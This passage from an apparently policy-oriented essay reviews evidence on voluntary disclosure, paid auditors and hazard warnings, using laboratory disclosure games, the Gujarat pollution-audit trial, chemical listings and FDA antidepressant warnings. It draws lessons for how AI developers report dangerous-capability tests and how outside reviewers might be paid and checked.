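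The main sessions took place at Harvard Business School with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. Each played 45 rounds, changing partners at random. In some sessions people kept the same role throughout and never learned how a round had turned out. In others they switched roles at random, with or without feedback after each round.

In the 2018 revision of the working paper by Jin and colleagues, senders across all sessions reported 11% of the 1s, 44.5% of the 2s, about 81% of the 3s and more than 90% of the 4s and 5s. Senders disclosed almost all the good news, as the theory predicts, but withheld more than half of the 2s.

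Without feedback, receivers responded to silence by guessing 2.24 on average when roles were fixed and 2.28 when they changed. The hidden numbers averaged 1.73 and 1.80, so receivers guessed too high even given how senders actually behaved, not only compared with the theory's prediction. They did infer something from silence, though. Someone who inferred nothing would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, and receivers' average guesses were about three-fifths of the way from 3 to the true averages.

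Receivers varied widely around that average. Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was and found that most were near one extreme or the other. Some read silence about correctly, while others treated it as if it carried no information.

### Why silence paid

A sender's best choice depends on what receivers guess after a report and after silence. With fixed roles and no feedback, the average guesses were as follows.

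| Secret number | Average guess if reported | Average guess if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.24 |

(Some receivers guessed above a low number even when they could see it, which Jin and colleagues put down to confusion in some cases and sympathy for the sender in others.)

Hiding a 1 raised the receiver's guess by a whole point. Hiding a 2 made almost no difference, and hiding a 3 was a mistake, though senders did it nearly a fifth of the time. Most senders understood their position well. When asked afterwards what receivers had guessed after silence, senders in the fixed-role sessions put the average at 2.27, close to the true 2.24. In more than 85% of their decisions, senders reported numbers above their own estimate and hid numbers below it.

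Receivers did worse because they misjudged how often senders reported their numbers. They thought only about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. Someone who thinks senders often hide middling numbers will see silence as only a mildly bad sign, when it mostly meant a 1 or a 2.

In the sessions where participants switched roles, they hid their own low numbers, then gave too much credit to others who stayed silent. Experience of hiding bad news was evidently not enough to make them suspicious of others' silence.

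Higher stakes did not improve receivers' decisions much either. Jin and colleagues had 57 people repeat one earlier decision for ten times the money, against a computer that copied a past opponent. Receivers lost about 9% of the best payoff they could have expected, compared with 10.5% before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### What feedback changed

In the feedback sessions, each pair saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess, and their own earnings after every round. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high usually guessed lower the next time a sender did not report the number.

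| | Average hidden number | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles, rounds 1–15 | 1.81 | 2.33 |
| No feedback, fixed roles, rounds 31–45 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Feedback, rounds 1–15 | 1.90 | 2.19 |
| Feedback, rounds 31–45 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

By the last third of the game, receivers with feedback had almost stopped overestimating hidden numbers. A sender with a 2 then lost about half a point or more by staying silent, and senders responded by reporting every 3 and two-thirds of the 2s in the last five rounds. In the same rounds, people who switched roles without feedback reported 85% of their 3s and 62% of their 2s. The difference for 2s was therefore small, and it is based on fewer than a hundred decisions.

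After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues also showed some players statistics on how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number. Players could have used these to work out the average hidden number exactly, but receivers' guesses did not improve over the next five rounds. In an early summary for VoxEU, an economics site, the researchers had written that such statistics improved guesses and recommended them as a realistic policy. The later version of the study, which included new sessions, found no significant effect. This suggests that a public table of which AI developers report which tests may not be enough to make customers suspicious of the gaps.

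Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure works best for qualities that buyers discover quickly after each purchase, such as whether a cereal is crunchy. A restaurant's kitchen hygiene is harder to discover, and an AI model's dangerous capabilities are probably harder still. A customer may use a model for years without learning whether it could help someone attack a power company. Even if such an attack happens, the customer may never hear which model the attacker used.

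### Later versions of the game

Other researchers have repeated the version without feedback and found the same pattern. Montero and Sheth (2021), in *Naivety about hidden information*, ran it in Nottingham with two receivers for each sender. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran it in Maryland and allowed only whole-number guesses.

| | Jin and colleagues | Montero and Sheth | Farina and Leccese |
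|---|---|---|---|
| Reported when the number was 1 | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| Reported when it was 2 | 42% | 27% | 29% |
| Reported when it was 3 | 82% | 63% | 73% |
| Reported when it was 4 | 94% | 84% | 92% |
| Reported when it was 5 | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.2 | 2.3 | Close to 3 |

(The average hidden number for Farina and Leccese is calculated from their reporting rates.) The error goes in the same direction everywhere but varies in size. Receivers in Maryland inferred almost nothing from silence, while those in Nottingham guessed only about 0.3 too high.

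Montero and Sheth also tested two changes that might have made receivers more suspicious. In one, the two receivers could discuss the round in a chat window before guessing. In the other, the secret number was described as a restaurant's hygiene rating, which restaurants in England can choose not to display, and the receivers as its customers. Average guesses after silence were 2.26 in the plain game, 2.23 with the chat and 2.19 with the restaurant, and the differences were not statistically significant. Montero and Sheth attributed incomplete disclosure partly to senders, since those with middling numbers would have earned more by reporting them more often.

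Farina and Leccese gave some senders two secret numbers and let them report both, one or neither. This version is closer to a system card, which covers several dangerous capabilities and may leave one out. Farina and Leccese expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number when the other was reported. Senders expected this too, so they reported 33% of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5% in the game with one number. But receivers did not become more skeptical, and their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3. Nobody received feedback, so senders could not learn that they were wrong. A firm with years of sales data seems unlikely to keep making the same mistake.

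People are also less skeptical when skepticism would lead them to an unpleasant conclusion. In Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), *Motivated Skepticism*, receivers had to work out a rank from a sender's true but often vague message. For some, the rank was a neutral number, and for others it reflected how well they had done on an IQ test. Receivers read vague messages less skeptically when the skeptical reading meant that they had done badly. When it meant that they had done well, they were no more skeptical than people in the neutral game. A company that has already built its business on a particular AI model may be in a similar position, because it would rather not conclude that the model is dangerous.

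### What people say and what they do

Surveys of how people react to safety labels or warnings usually ask what they think or what they would do. Jin and colleagues collected both stated beliefs and paid decisions, and the two did not always agree. By the end of the feedback sessions, receivers' guesses were nearly perfect. Yet the same people estimated, on average, that senders had reported a 2 32% of the time, when the true figure was 50%. That gap was at least as wide as in the sessions without feedback. Receivers had learned to guess low but still could not accurately describe what senders did, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the improvement in their guesses.

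The opposite error is probably more common with warnings. A person loses nothing by telling an interviewer that they would avoid an AI model without published safety tests, but a company that does avoid one gives up a useful product or pays more for another. Interview answers can show whether people understood a warning and whether it worried them, but they are weak evidence about sales, which developers respond to.

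An advantage of the laboratory games is that mistakes cost players money, but the games are otherwise very different from the market for AI. The players were mostly students. Receivers bore the whole loss from a wrong guess, while much of the harm from a dangerous capability falls on third parties. Receivers also knew that the sender had a number to report, whereas an AI developer's customers often do not know whether it has a result for a particular test, which makes silence easier to excuse. However, a security team or regulator that reads system cards as part of its job should do better than a student meeting the problem for the first time, particularly if it has a fixed rule for treating missing results.

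### Why a paid checker tends to please the client

The computer in these games guaranteed that every report was true. In a real market this is the job of an auditor, inspector or laboratory, and the firm being inspected commonly chooses and pays them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that a firm can shop around for an auditor who will give it a good report, and can make payment depend on the result. An auditor with a reputation for leniency then wins business from other firms too. If both sides know in advance what result will be reported, the auditor can also save money by skipping the measurements, and so offer the lowest price.

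The auditor's choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let G be what the auditor gains from a false report, in future fees and in work avoided. Let p be the chance of being caught and L the loss if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if

p × L > G.

When the client hires the auditor, G is large. If nobody repeats the measurements, p is close to zero, so even a severe penalty does little to deter a false report.

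Some auditors care about more than money, and a good reputation can be valuable. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence from Gujarat that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They doubt that reputation is enough, and point to American credit-rating agencies, which were few and well known but still issued unreliable ratings before the financial crisis. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

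Auditors may misreport without intending to. Bazerman and co-authors argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial however hard they try. If they are right, changing auditors' pay might do little good. The Gujarat trial partly tested whether it would help.

### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. An auditing firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state pollution board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently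 did not take all of the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board on a trial of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and kept the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

| Change | How it worked | Effect on the auditor's choice |
|---|---|---|
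| Random assignment | The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each plant had to use | Lowers G, since a lenient auditor cannot win the plant's business |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements | Lowers G, since the fee no longer comes from the plant |
| Repeat measurements | Engineering colleges measured again, unannounced, for a random 20% of readings | Raises p |
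| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Raises L |

The repeat measurements put pressure on the auditors under the new rules and let the researchers check the auditors' reports. The colleges tested for the same pollutants, at the same points in the plant and with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

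Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. This suggests that auditors picked figures that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

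The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked for plants in both groups during the same season, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came from more honest firms joining the scheme. It is also evidence that auditors can stop siding with clients when their incentives change.

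Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. About 30% of the plants under the new rules also filed no report each year, much as before, although the law allowed the state to close them for it. Duflo and colleagues see signs that some of the dirtiest plants under the old rules were among those that did not file.

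### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

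The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were so far over the limit that they could cut a great deal and still exceed it. For example, the limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, was 30 milligrams per liter, and plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the limit itself, but it would still leave these plants at about five times the limit on average.

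Honest audit reports gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to act, because the pollution board was most likely to punish them. When the board's own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the board threatened closure or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. In a place where the regulator never punished anyone, the same audit reform might have produced better reports without reducing pollution.

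The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on extremely high readings from several plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of values, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the high readings were genuine.

### What the trial cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they also doubted that each would work alone. If auditors get higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can simply keep the extra money or give some of it back to the plant. If someone checks their work but the plant still hires them, they can still win business by being lenient.

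The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence that repeat measurements improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other such plants, apparently because they realized they could be checked again.

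A two-year trial also doesn't show whether the gains would last. Duflo and colleagues point out that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. A permanent scheme would need a way to check the colleges too.

### When there is no agreed way to measure

Capability tests differ from pollution readings in ways that affect every part of the Gujarat scheme, most importantly because two honest testers can get very different results. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college used the same method on the same chimney, so when the auditor's readings were repeatedly lower, dishonesty was the likely explanation. Capability results depend on elicitation, so an honest reviewer who allows one attempt may report a failure where another, who allows ten, reports a success. Repeat tests therefore do little to raise p, because a reviewer who deliberately made a weak effort can say that the method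 was reasonable.

One remedy is to require reviewers to run a named set of questions with stated tools and a stated number of attempts, so that someone else can repeat the test and compare the scores. This would expose invented or misreported scores, which were the main problem in Gujarat. But it would only confirm the score on that test, and a model may be more dangerous than the test can show.

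Paying reviewers for accuracy would also need a different design. The Gujarat formula treated the college's reading as the truth. In a capability test, a reviewer who finds more than the second tester may have done better work, and a bonus for agreement would encourage both to run the same undemanding test. A fairer scheme might pay reviewers for the most capable behavior they find that someone else can reproduce. A successful attack that others can repeat proves that the model is capable of it, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model is not.

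Even an honest auditor can measure only the conditions on the day of the visit. Plants in Gujarat knew when auditors were coming and could run their filters or turn down their boilers that day. AI developers usually decide which outside reviewers to admit, and they can similarly give reviewers an early version of a model or too little time to test it. Assigning reviewers at random and paying them centrally would not solve this unless they also had a right to test the model that customers will use.

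The small number of AI developers also makes false reports harder to detect. Duflo and colleagues could recognize false reports partly because hundreds of readings were just below a legal limit. An AI developer releases a few major models a year and reports a handful of scores for each, often against thresholds it set itself. One score just below a threshold might be luck, an honest result or a sign of manipulation, and there are rarely enough similar scores to tell which.

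## How buyers respond to chemical hazard information

Players in the laboratory games lost money when they misread a report, but people who read about dangerous chemicals have more varied interests. Industrial purchasers use the chemicals in their products and expose their own workers to them, and consumers buy those products. Economists have most closely studied investors in the manufacturers and people living beside the factories, using pollution figures. The best evidence about hazard listing comes from industrial purchasers in Europe.

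### Pollution figures are not hazard classes

Under a 1986 law, American manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed toxic substance must report how many pounds of it they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory. The first figures, for 1987, came out in June 1989. Nobody had tracked these releases before then.

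The inventory shows how much of a substance left a factory, and its totals count a pound of ammonium sulfate the same as a pound of arsenic. A hazard class describes the substance itself, regardless of how much escapes. Studies of the inventory therefore cannot show what buyers do when a chemical moves into a worse class. They are still relevant here because the harm from releases falls on third parties, as does the harm from an AI model's cyber capability. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that a factory's releases usually do not affect how useful its products are, so only customers who prefer "green" goods would have a reason to buy less.

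### Investors

To measure how investors react to news, economists calculate an *abnormal return* for each company:

abnormal return = actual return on its shares − return expected from the market's movement that day

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns on the day the first figures came out, losing an average of $4.1 million in stock value. Newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

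Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the emissions data were published later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This fits their view that financial markets can push firms to clean up, but the biggest polluters may simply have had the most to lose on the stock market and the most pollution they could cut cheaply.

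Bui noticed a statistical problem with the share-price studies. Every company's figures came out on the same day, so any other news that affected polluting industries that day would have moved their shares together, yet the studies treated each company as a separate piece of evidence. If n companies' abnormal returns each have variance σ² and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

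(σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

If 100 companies had a correlation of only 0.05, for example, the true margin of error would be about 2.4 times what it would be if the companies were independent. When Bui allowed for the shared date, the fall in oil companies' shares was no longer statistically significant, and oil companies that reported releases did no worse than those that did not. Hamilton's average across all industries could still be right, but it is less certain than it first appeared.

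Investors' later reactions differed between industries. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) reports that investors punished chemical companies when releases rose and rewarded electric utilities when releases fell, but did not react to pulp and paper companies. Bui also describes work by Khanna and co-authors, who found that chemical companies' shares fell after repeated reports. They suggest that a single report may not affect investors, who need several years of figures to compare a company with others.

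### Neighbors

If people dislike living near toxic releases and learn about them from the inventory, house prices should fall where reported releases are high. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) tested this in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes, 137 of which had reported releases in 1987. The study tracked repeat sales of the same homes and adjusted for school quality, new construction and local unemployment.

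| Releases compared | Size of difference | Estimated gain in house prices where releases were lower | Largest gain consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total releases in the first report | 408,521 lb | 0.095% | 0.33% |
| Change in total releases in the second year of reports | 17,700 lb | 0.015% | 0.08% |
| Change in cancer-causing releases over the first three years | About 18,000 lb | 0.20% | 0.43% |

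Each row shows a difference of one standard deviation, which is large for these data. Only the estimate for cancer-causing releases was statistically significant, and only when Bui and Mayer also counted half of the releases from adjoining areas. The top of the range in the first row would add only $660 to the price of a $200,000 house.

Bui and Mayer found no link between releases and house prices when they looked at changes within the same places. In 1990, ZIP codes with 10% more releases did have house prices about 0.14% lower, but polluting plants tend to be in poorer, industrial areas, so simply comparing places would have been misleading.

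Residents might already have known about the pollution before the first report. However, house prices barely reacted to later changes either, even in places where many people read newspapers. Bui and Mayer doubt that the public can make sense of such complex data. They also mention a study by Gayer, Hamilton and Viscusi in which house prices responded to differences in cancer risk once residents had information about them. People may find it easier to act on an estimate of their own risk than on the number of pounds of pollution released.

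The Massachusetts result may not hold everywhere. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe how the EPA required several additional heavily polluting industries to report in 1998, and how their figures became public in 2000. Sanders found that additional inventory data did lead households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

Reported releases in Massachusetts fell by 70% between 1987 and 1992, even though house prices responded weakly. Bui and Mayer found that the cuts were no larger in places with more college graduates or registered voters, so local activism probably wasn't the main cause. However, Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, cites a comparison of states that found larger cuts where more people belonged to environmental groups.

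### Industrial purchasers in Europe

The EU's Candidate List of substances of very high concern depends much more directly on hazard. A chemical qualifies if, for example, it meets the criteria for category 1A or 1B for cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, or is toxic and builds up in the environment. Suppliers must then send their customers safety data sheets and notify the authorities about articles that contain it. Some substances later move to the Authorisation List, and companies then need permission to keep using them after a set date.

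ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021), from the European Chemicals Agency, studied 97 substances in Sweden between 1992 and 2016. All were on the Candidate List by the end, and 36 had moved to the Authorisation List. The agency compared those 36 with a weighted mix of the others, chosen to match their earlier trend. The estimated effect of authorisation listing on the logarithm of volume was −0.528, which is a fall of

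1 − e^(−0.528) ≈ 41%.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 3% to 64%, so the effect could have been small. Swedish consumers may also have kept buying imported goods made with the same substances. The comparison substances were on the Candidate List too, so the 41% is the effect of adding a permission requirement to a hazard listing, not the effect of hazard information alone.

ECHA tried to measure the effect of Candidate listing by tracking factories' releases into wastewater. Releases of 1,2-dichloroethane, a solvent, fell by about 66% between 2011 and 2017 relative to a mix of five unlisted pollutants that had previously followed the same trend. Results for two other groups of listed chemicals were unreliable. One group had no good match among the unlisted pollutants. Releases of the other fell by an estimated 74%, but only after a two-year delay, and the result failed a statistical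 check. The solvent's users could also see that an authorisation requirement might follow, so even that result doesn't isolate the effect of hazard information.

### What consumers see

Consumers get less hazard information than industrial purchasers do. Postle, Clarke and colleagues (2017) note in *Study on the regulatory fitness of the legislative framework* that the United States and Canada adopted the Globally Harmonized System only for transport and workplaces, while the EU also applies it to consumer products. An American household cleaner therefore does not have to carry the international hazard symbols.

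People who see the symbols tend to understand the flame and the skull and crossbones better than the symbol for long-term dangers such as cancer, a human silhouette with a white starburst on the chest. Someone who understands a symbol may still buy the product but store it more carefully.

EU law also lets consumers ask whether an article contains a substance of very high concern, and the supplier has 45 days to answer. The British government's *Review of Article 33 duties on suppliers to provide information* found that many suppliers were unsure whether their articles contained hazardous substances, so shoppers who ask may not learn what they need to avoid them.

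### Proposition 65 and warnings on nearly everything

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Private groups can sue a business that fails to warn and keep a quarter of any civil penalty.

Some companies change their products to avoid the warning. In 2011 California listed 4-methylimidazole, a by-product of making some caramel colorings. The next year Coca-Cola and PepsiCo said they were having suppliers change the process so their colas would not need a cancer label. They acted before shoppers had seen any such label, so they were responding to the law and to the sales they expected to lose. The law's overall effect is hard to estimate because the law covers the whole state and companies often sell the reformulated product elsewhere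 too, which leaves few unaffected products for comparison.

Other companies print the warning. A business does not have to warn if exposure is low enough, but it must prove this if it is taken to court. An unnecessary warning costs little by comparison, so cautious sellers add one when in doubt.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 products expose buyers to a harmful amount of some chemical. If those 100 and 50 harmless products carry a warning, two-thirds of the products with warnings are harmful. If 800 harmless products carry one instead, the share drops to 100 ÷ 900, or about 11%, barely above the 10% for all products. Shoppers then have good reason to ignore the warning. Once they do, sellers lose fewer sales by adding it, so even more of them will.

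In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers in California had to warn customers about cancer, because roasting produces acrylamide, which is on the state's list. The state exempted coffee the following year after concluding that drinking it posed no significant cancer risk.

A similar problem could arise with AI if developers gave every new model their "High" rating as a precaution. Each rating might be defensible, but customers could no longer use the ratings to choose between models. Scores on the same test would still be informative.

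### Switching to a less-tested chemical

Manufacturers use bisphenol A in some plastics and also used it to coat the paper in till receipts. After evidence grew that it interferes with hormones, some manufacturers replaced it with bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that scientists had studied much less. Later research found that bisphenol S has similar effects on hormones, and in 2023 the EU added it to the Candidate List of substances of very high concern, which already included bisphenol A.

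An EU restriction on bisphenol A in receipt paper took effect in January 2020. ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020) found that 43% of respondents had already stopped using bisphenol A by mid-2019. Neither this figure nor the fall in Swedish volumes can show whether people became safer, because that depends on what companies used instead.

Companies make this mistake when they treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. Suppose tests put a chemical at level 4 on the earlier hazard scale from 1 to 5. A buyer who assumes that an untested chemical with a similar structure has the average hazard, 3, will switch to it. But chemicals with similar structures often have similar effects, so 4 may be the better guess. In that case, switching costs money and has no expected benefit. It also rewards the maker of the untested chemical for not testing.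 A customer buying AI services could make the same mistake by leaving a developer that reports a dangerous capability for a rival that has published no test of it.

### Buyers' choices or expected regulation

ECHA's 2020 report also asked companies why they had replaced hazardous substances. Eighty-one companies gave 265 answers.

| Reason | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| REACH restrictions and authorisation | 34% |
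| Other REACH procedures and EU rules | 13% |
| Customer demand | 13% |
| The company's own sustainability policy | 13% |
| Public image | 8% |
| New market opportunities | 6% |
| Financial benefits | 2% |
| Competitors doing the same | 2% |
| Other | 9% |

The survey went mainly to companies already affected by the rules, so it probably overstates how important regulation is to industry in general. But regulation also created some of the customer demand. Companies said in interviews that customers may have to switch once a substance is restricted, which encourages manufacturers to make alternatives.

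Many companies also acted before they had to. According to 33% of the answers about restrictions, substitution began when an upcoming proposal was announced, while only 30% gave the final decision as the starting point. For authorisation, more than half of the answers placed the start before the substance was added to the Authorisation List. These companies responded to a hazard finding largely because they expected legal consequences.

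Investors may have reasoned similarly. Cohen reviews several studies of share prices after oil spills, chemical accidents and prosecutions, and reports that the losses were no larger than the fines and clean-up costs investors could expect. The studies therefore show little sign of a separate penalty for a damaged reputation, though Cohen considers the question unsettled.

Bui's evidence from oil refineries also suggests that regulation caused most of the drop in toxic releases. Refineries became much cleaner after 1987, and not by switching to unlisted substances. Their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which the law already limited, and were lower in states that had set targets for reducing them. Bui concludes that the inventory probably had its effect mainly through state and local governments, which used the published figures to regulate more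 strictly.

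## How prescribers and patients respond to drug warnings

Warnings about prescription drugs work mainly through prescribers, usually doctors, who choose on their patients' behalf. Like the industrial purchasers in Europe, doctors have the training to understand a hazard finding and may face legal trouble if they ignore one. But they do not suffer the side effect, and they can avoid blame by not prescribing, even when the drug would help. Patients can also refuse a drug or stop taking it after seeing the news.

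### What 49 studies found

The FDA can warn about a drug's risks by writing to doctors, publishing advisories or changing the drug's label. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) systematically reviewed how well these warnings work, and the full review appeared in 2012. The reviewers screened 1,432 articles from 1990 to 2010 and kept 49, covering 16 drugs or drug classes. A third were about antidepressants, and 25 examined boxed warnings. The studies differed too much to yield one average effect, but the response depended on what the FDA had advised.

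| FDA's advice | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful, because the drug can have a serious side effect | Ranged from almost none to the largest falls in use | Patients moved from the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to other drugs |
| Do not give the drug to certain patients | Use fell among those patients and among others | Antidepressants |
| Do not combine it with certain drugs | Slow decline, often after repeated warnings | Cisapride, for heartburn: first letter in 1995, large change only after a third alert in 1998 |
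| Test or monitor patients more | Little or no lasting increase in monitoring | No more glucose tests for patients on antipsychotics |

Doctors often responded to advice about monitoring by prescribing the drug less, which also spared them the extra work. UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), a press release about the review, quotes Dusetzina's view that simple, specific and repeated messages worked best, particularly when patients had an alternative. Warnings were more likely to affect new patients than people already taking the drug.

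Doctors and patients were largely unaware of the specific recommendations, so they may react to news that a drug is dangerous without learning which patients it endangers. *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, by Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues, found this pattern with another diabetes drug. The advisories identified which patients were most at risk of bladder cancer, but use fell substantially across the whole population, with no sign that doctors had singled out those patients.

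### The antidepressant warnings

In 2003 and 2004 the FDA issued several advisories about suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people taking antidepressants. In October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning for all antidepressants, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

The evidence came from placebo-controlled trials. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026), in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*, report that suicidal thoughts or behavior were 1.95 times as common among children on the drugs as among those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. All three worked at the FDA, and two contributed research to its original decision. They also cite a later analysis of 372 trials with 99,231 adults. Among adults under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on the drugs. There was no net effect among those aged 25 to 64, and the drugs appeared protective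 for those 65 and older.

Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026), writing in the policy magazine Regulation, want the FDA to move the warning to a less prominent part of the label. In their reply to Stone and colleagues, published by the Cato Institute, they object that most of the individual drugs showed no statistically significant effect. This is a weak objection, because trials of a single drug may include too few cases to detect a real effect, which is why researchers combine them. A better objection is that the trials were not designed to measure suicidality, and most of the recorded events were suicidal thoughts, not attempts.

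### How researchers measured the response

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, used insurance records from 11 US health plans for 2000 to 2010. Their method, an *interrupted time series*, fits a trend to the period before an event, projects it forward and compares the projection with what happened. Apart from seasonal adjustments, their model has the form

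y = a + b·t + W × (c + d·s + e·s²) + error,

where y is the share of people receiving an antidepressant in a quarter, t is time, W is 0 before the warnings and 1 after them, and s is the time since the warnings. The first two terms give the projected trend, and the part in brackets gives the estimated effect. Lu and colleagues left out the five quarters from late 2003 to the end of 2004, when the advisories and news coverage were building up.

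These are their estimates for the second year after the warnings. The first two rows are calculated from the changes they report.

| | Ages 10–17 | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected share on antidepressants | 2.25% | 5.01% | 11.21% |
| Estimated actual share | 1.55% | 3.79% | 9.59% |
| Relative change in use | −31.0% | −24.3% | −14.5% |
| Relative change in poisonings by psychiatric drugs | +21.7% | +33.7% | +5.2% (not statistically significant) |

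Antidepressant use also fell among adults aged 30 and over, whom the warnings never targeted. The absolute fall was more than twice as large as among adolescents because these adults were much more likely to take antidepressants.

An interrupted time series is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because it allows for an existing trend. If use had been rising steadily and then levelled off, a simple comparison could miss the change. But the result depends on the projected trend, which Lu and colleagues fitted to 15 quarters and extended another 13, to the end of 2006. If the growth in prescribing would have slowed anyway, the true effect was smaller than 31%.

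The method also cannot separate the effects of events that happen together. Stone and colleagues note that several antidepressants lost patent protection in this period and that manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006. Alarming news reports and lawsuits had begun before the boxed warning. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to the warnings and the media coverage together, a more defensible conclusion than blaming the label alone. An abrupt fall at the expected time is still good evidence that the controversy reduced prescribing, even if the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

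### Did suicide attempts rise?

The health plans did not record suicide attempts consistently, so Lu and colleagues counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychiatric drugs instead. The increases in the table amount to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people.

Seven critical letters followed. In one, quoted in Mad in America's *Here's the Real Data* (2014), Barber, Miller and Azrael wrote that their earlier paper was Lu and colleagues' only source for calling the measure valid. That paper showed that the measure missed 60% of hospital cases coded as deliberate self-harm, and that a third of the cases it captured were something else. Barber and co-authors also pointed to five national data sources that showed no increase in attempts. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told PsychiatryOnline (2014) that accidental poisonings from stimulants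 had risen substantially and could explain the result.

In *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum*, Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) argued that missing many attempts makes a change harder to detect but does not create a false one. In three health systems with better records, 62% to 80% of adolescents' poisonings were deliberate. They also stressed that the trend had changed abruptly, at a time they had specified in advance. Their answer on the missed cases is reasonable, but a rise in accidental poisonings could still have distorted the trend.

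Lu and colleagues' own figures also cast some doubt on the theory that lost treatment caused the poisonings. Among girls aged 10 to 17, antidepressant use fell by 35% but poisonings barely changed. Among boys of the same age, use fell by 26% and poisonings roughly doubled, though with a very wide margin of error. If the theory were right, the larger fall in treatment should probably have produced at least some increase in poisonings among girls. The theory fits young adults better, since poisonings rose in both sexes.

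### Did suicides rise?

Lu and colleagues found no change in suicides through 2008 in the health plans they studied. A later study by Lu and other researchers, using national death records, found an increase. PsychiatryOnline's *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020) summarizes that study's argument that the warnings interrupted a downward trend. In Medical Xpress (2022), the researchers estimated almost 6,000 excess suicides among young people from 2005 to 2010.

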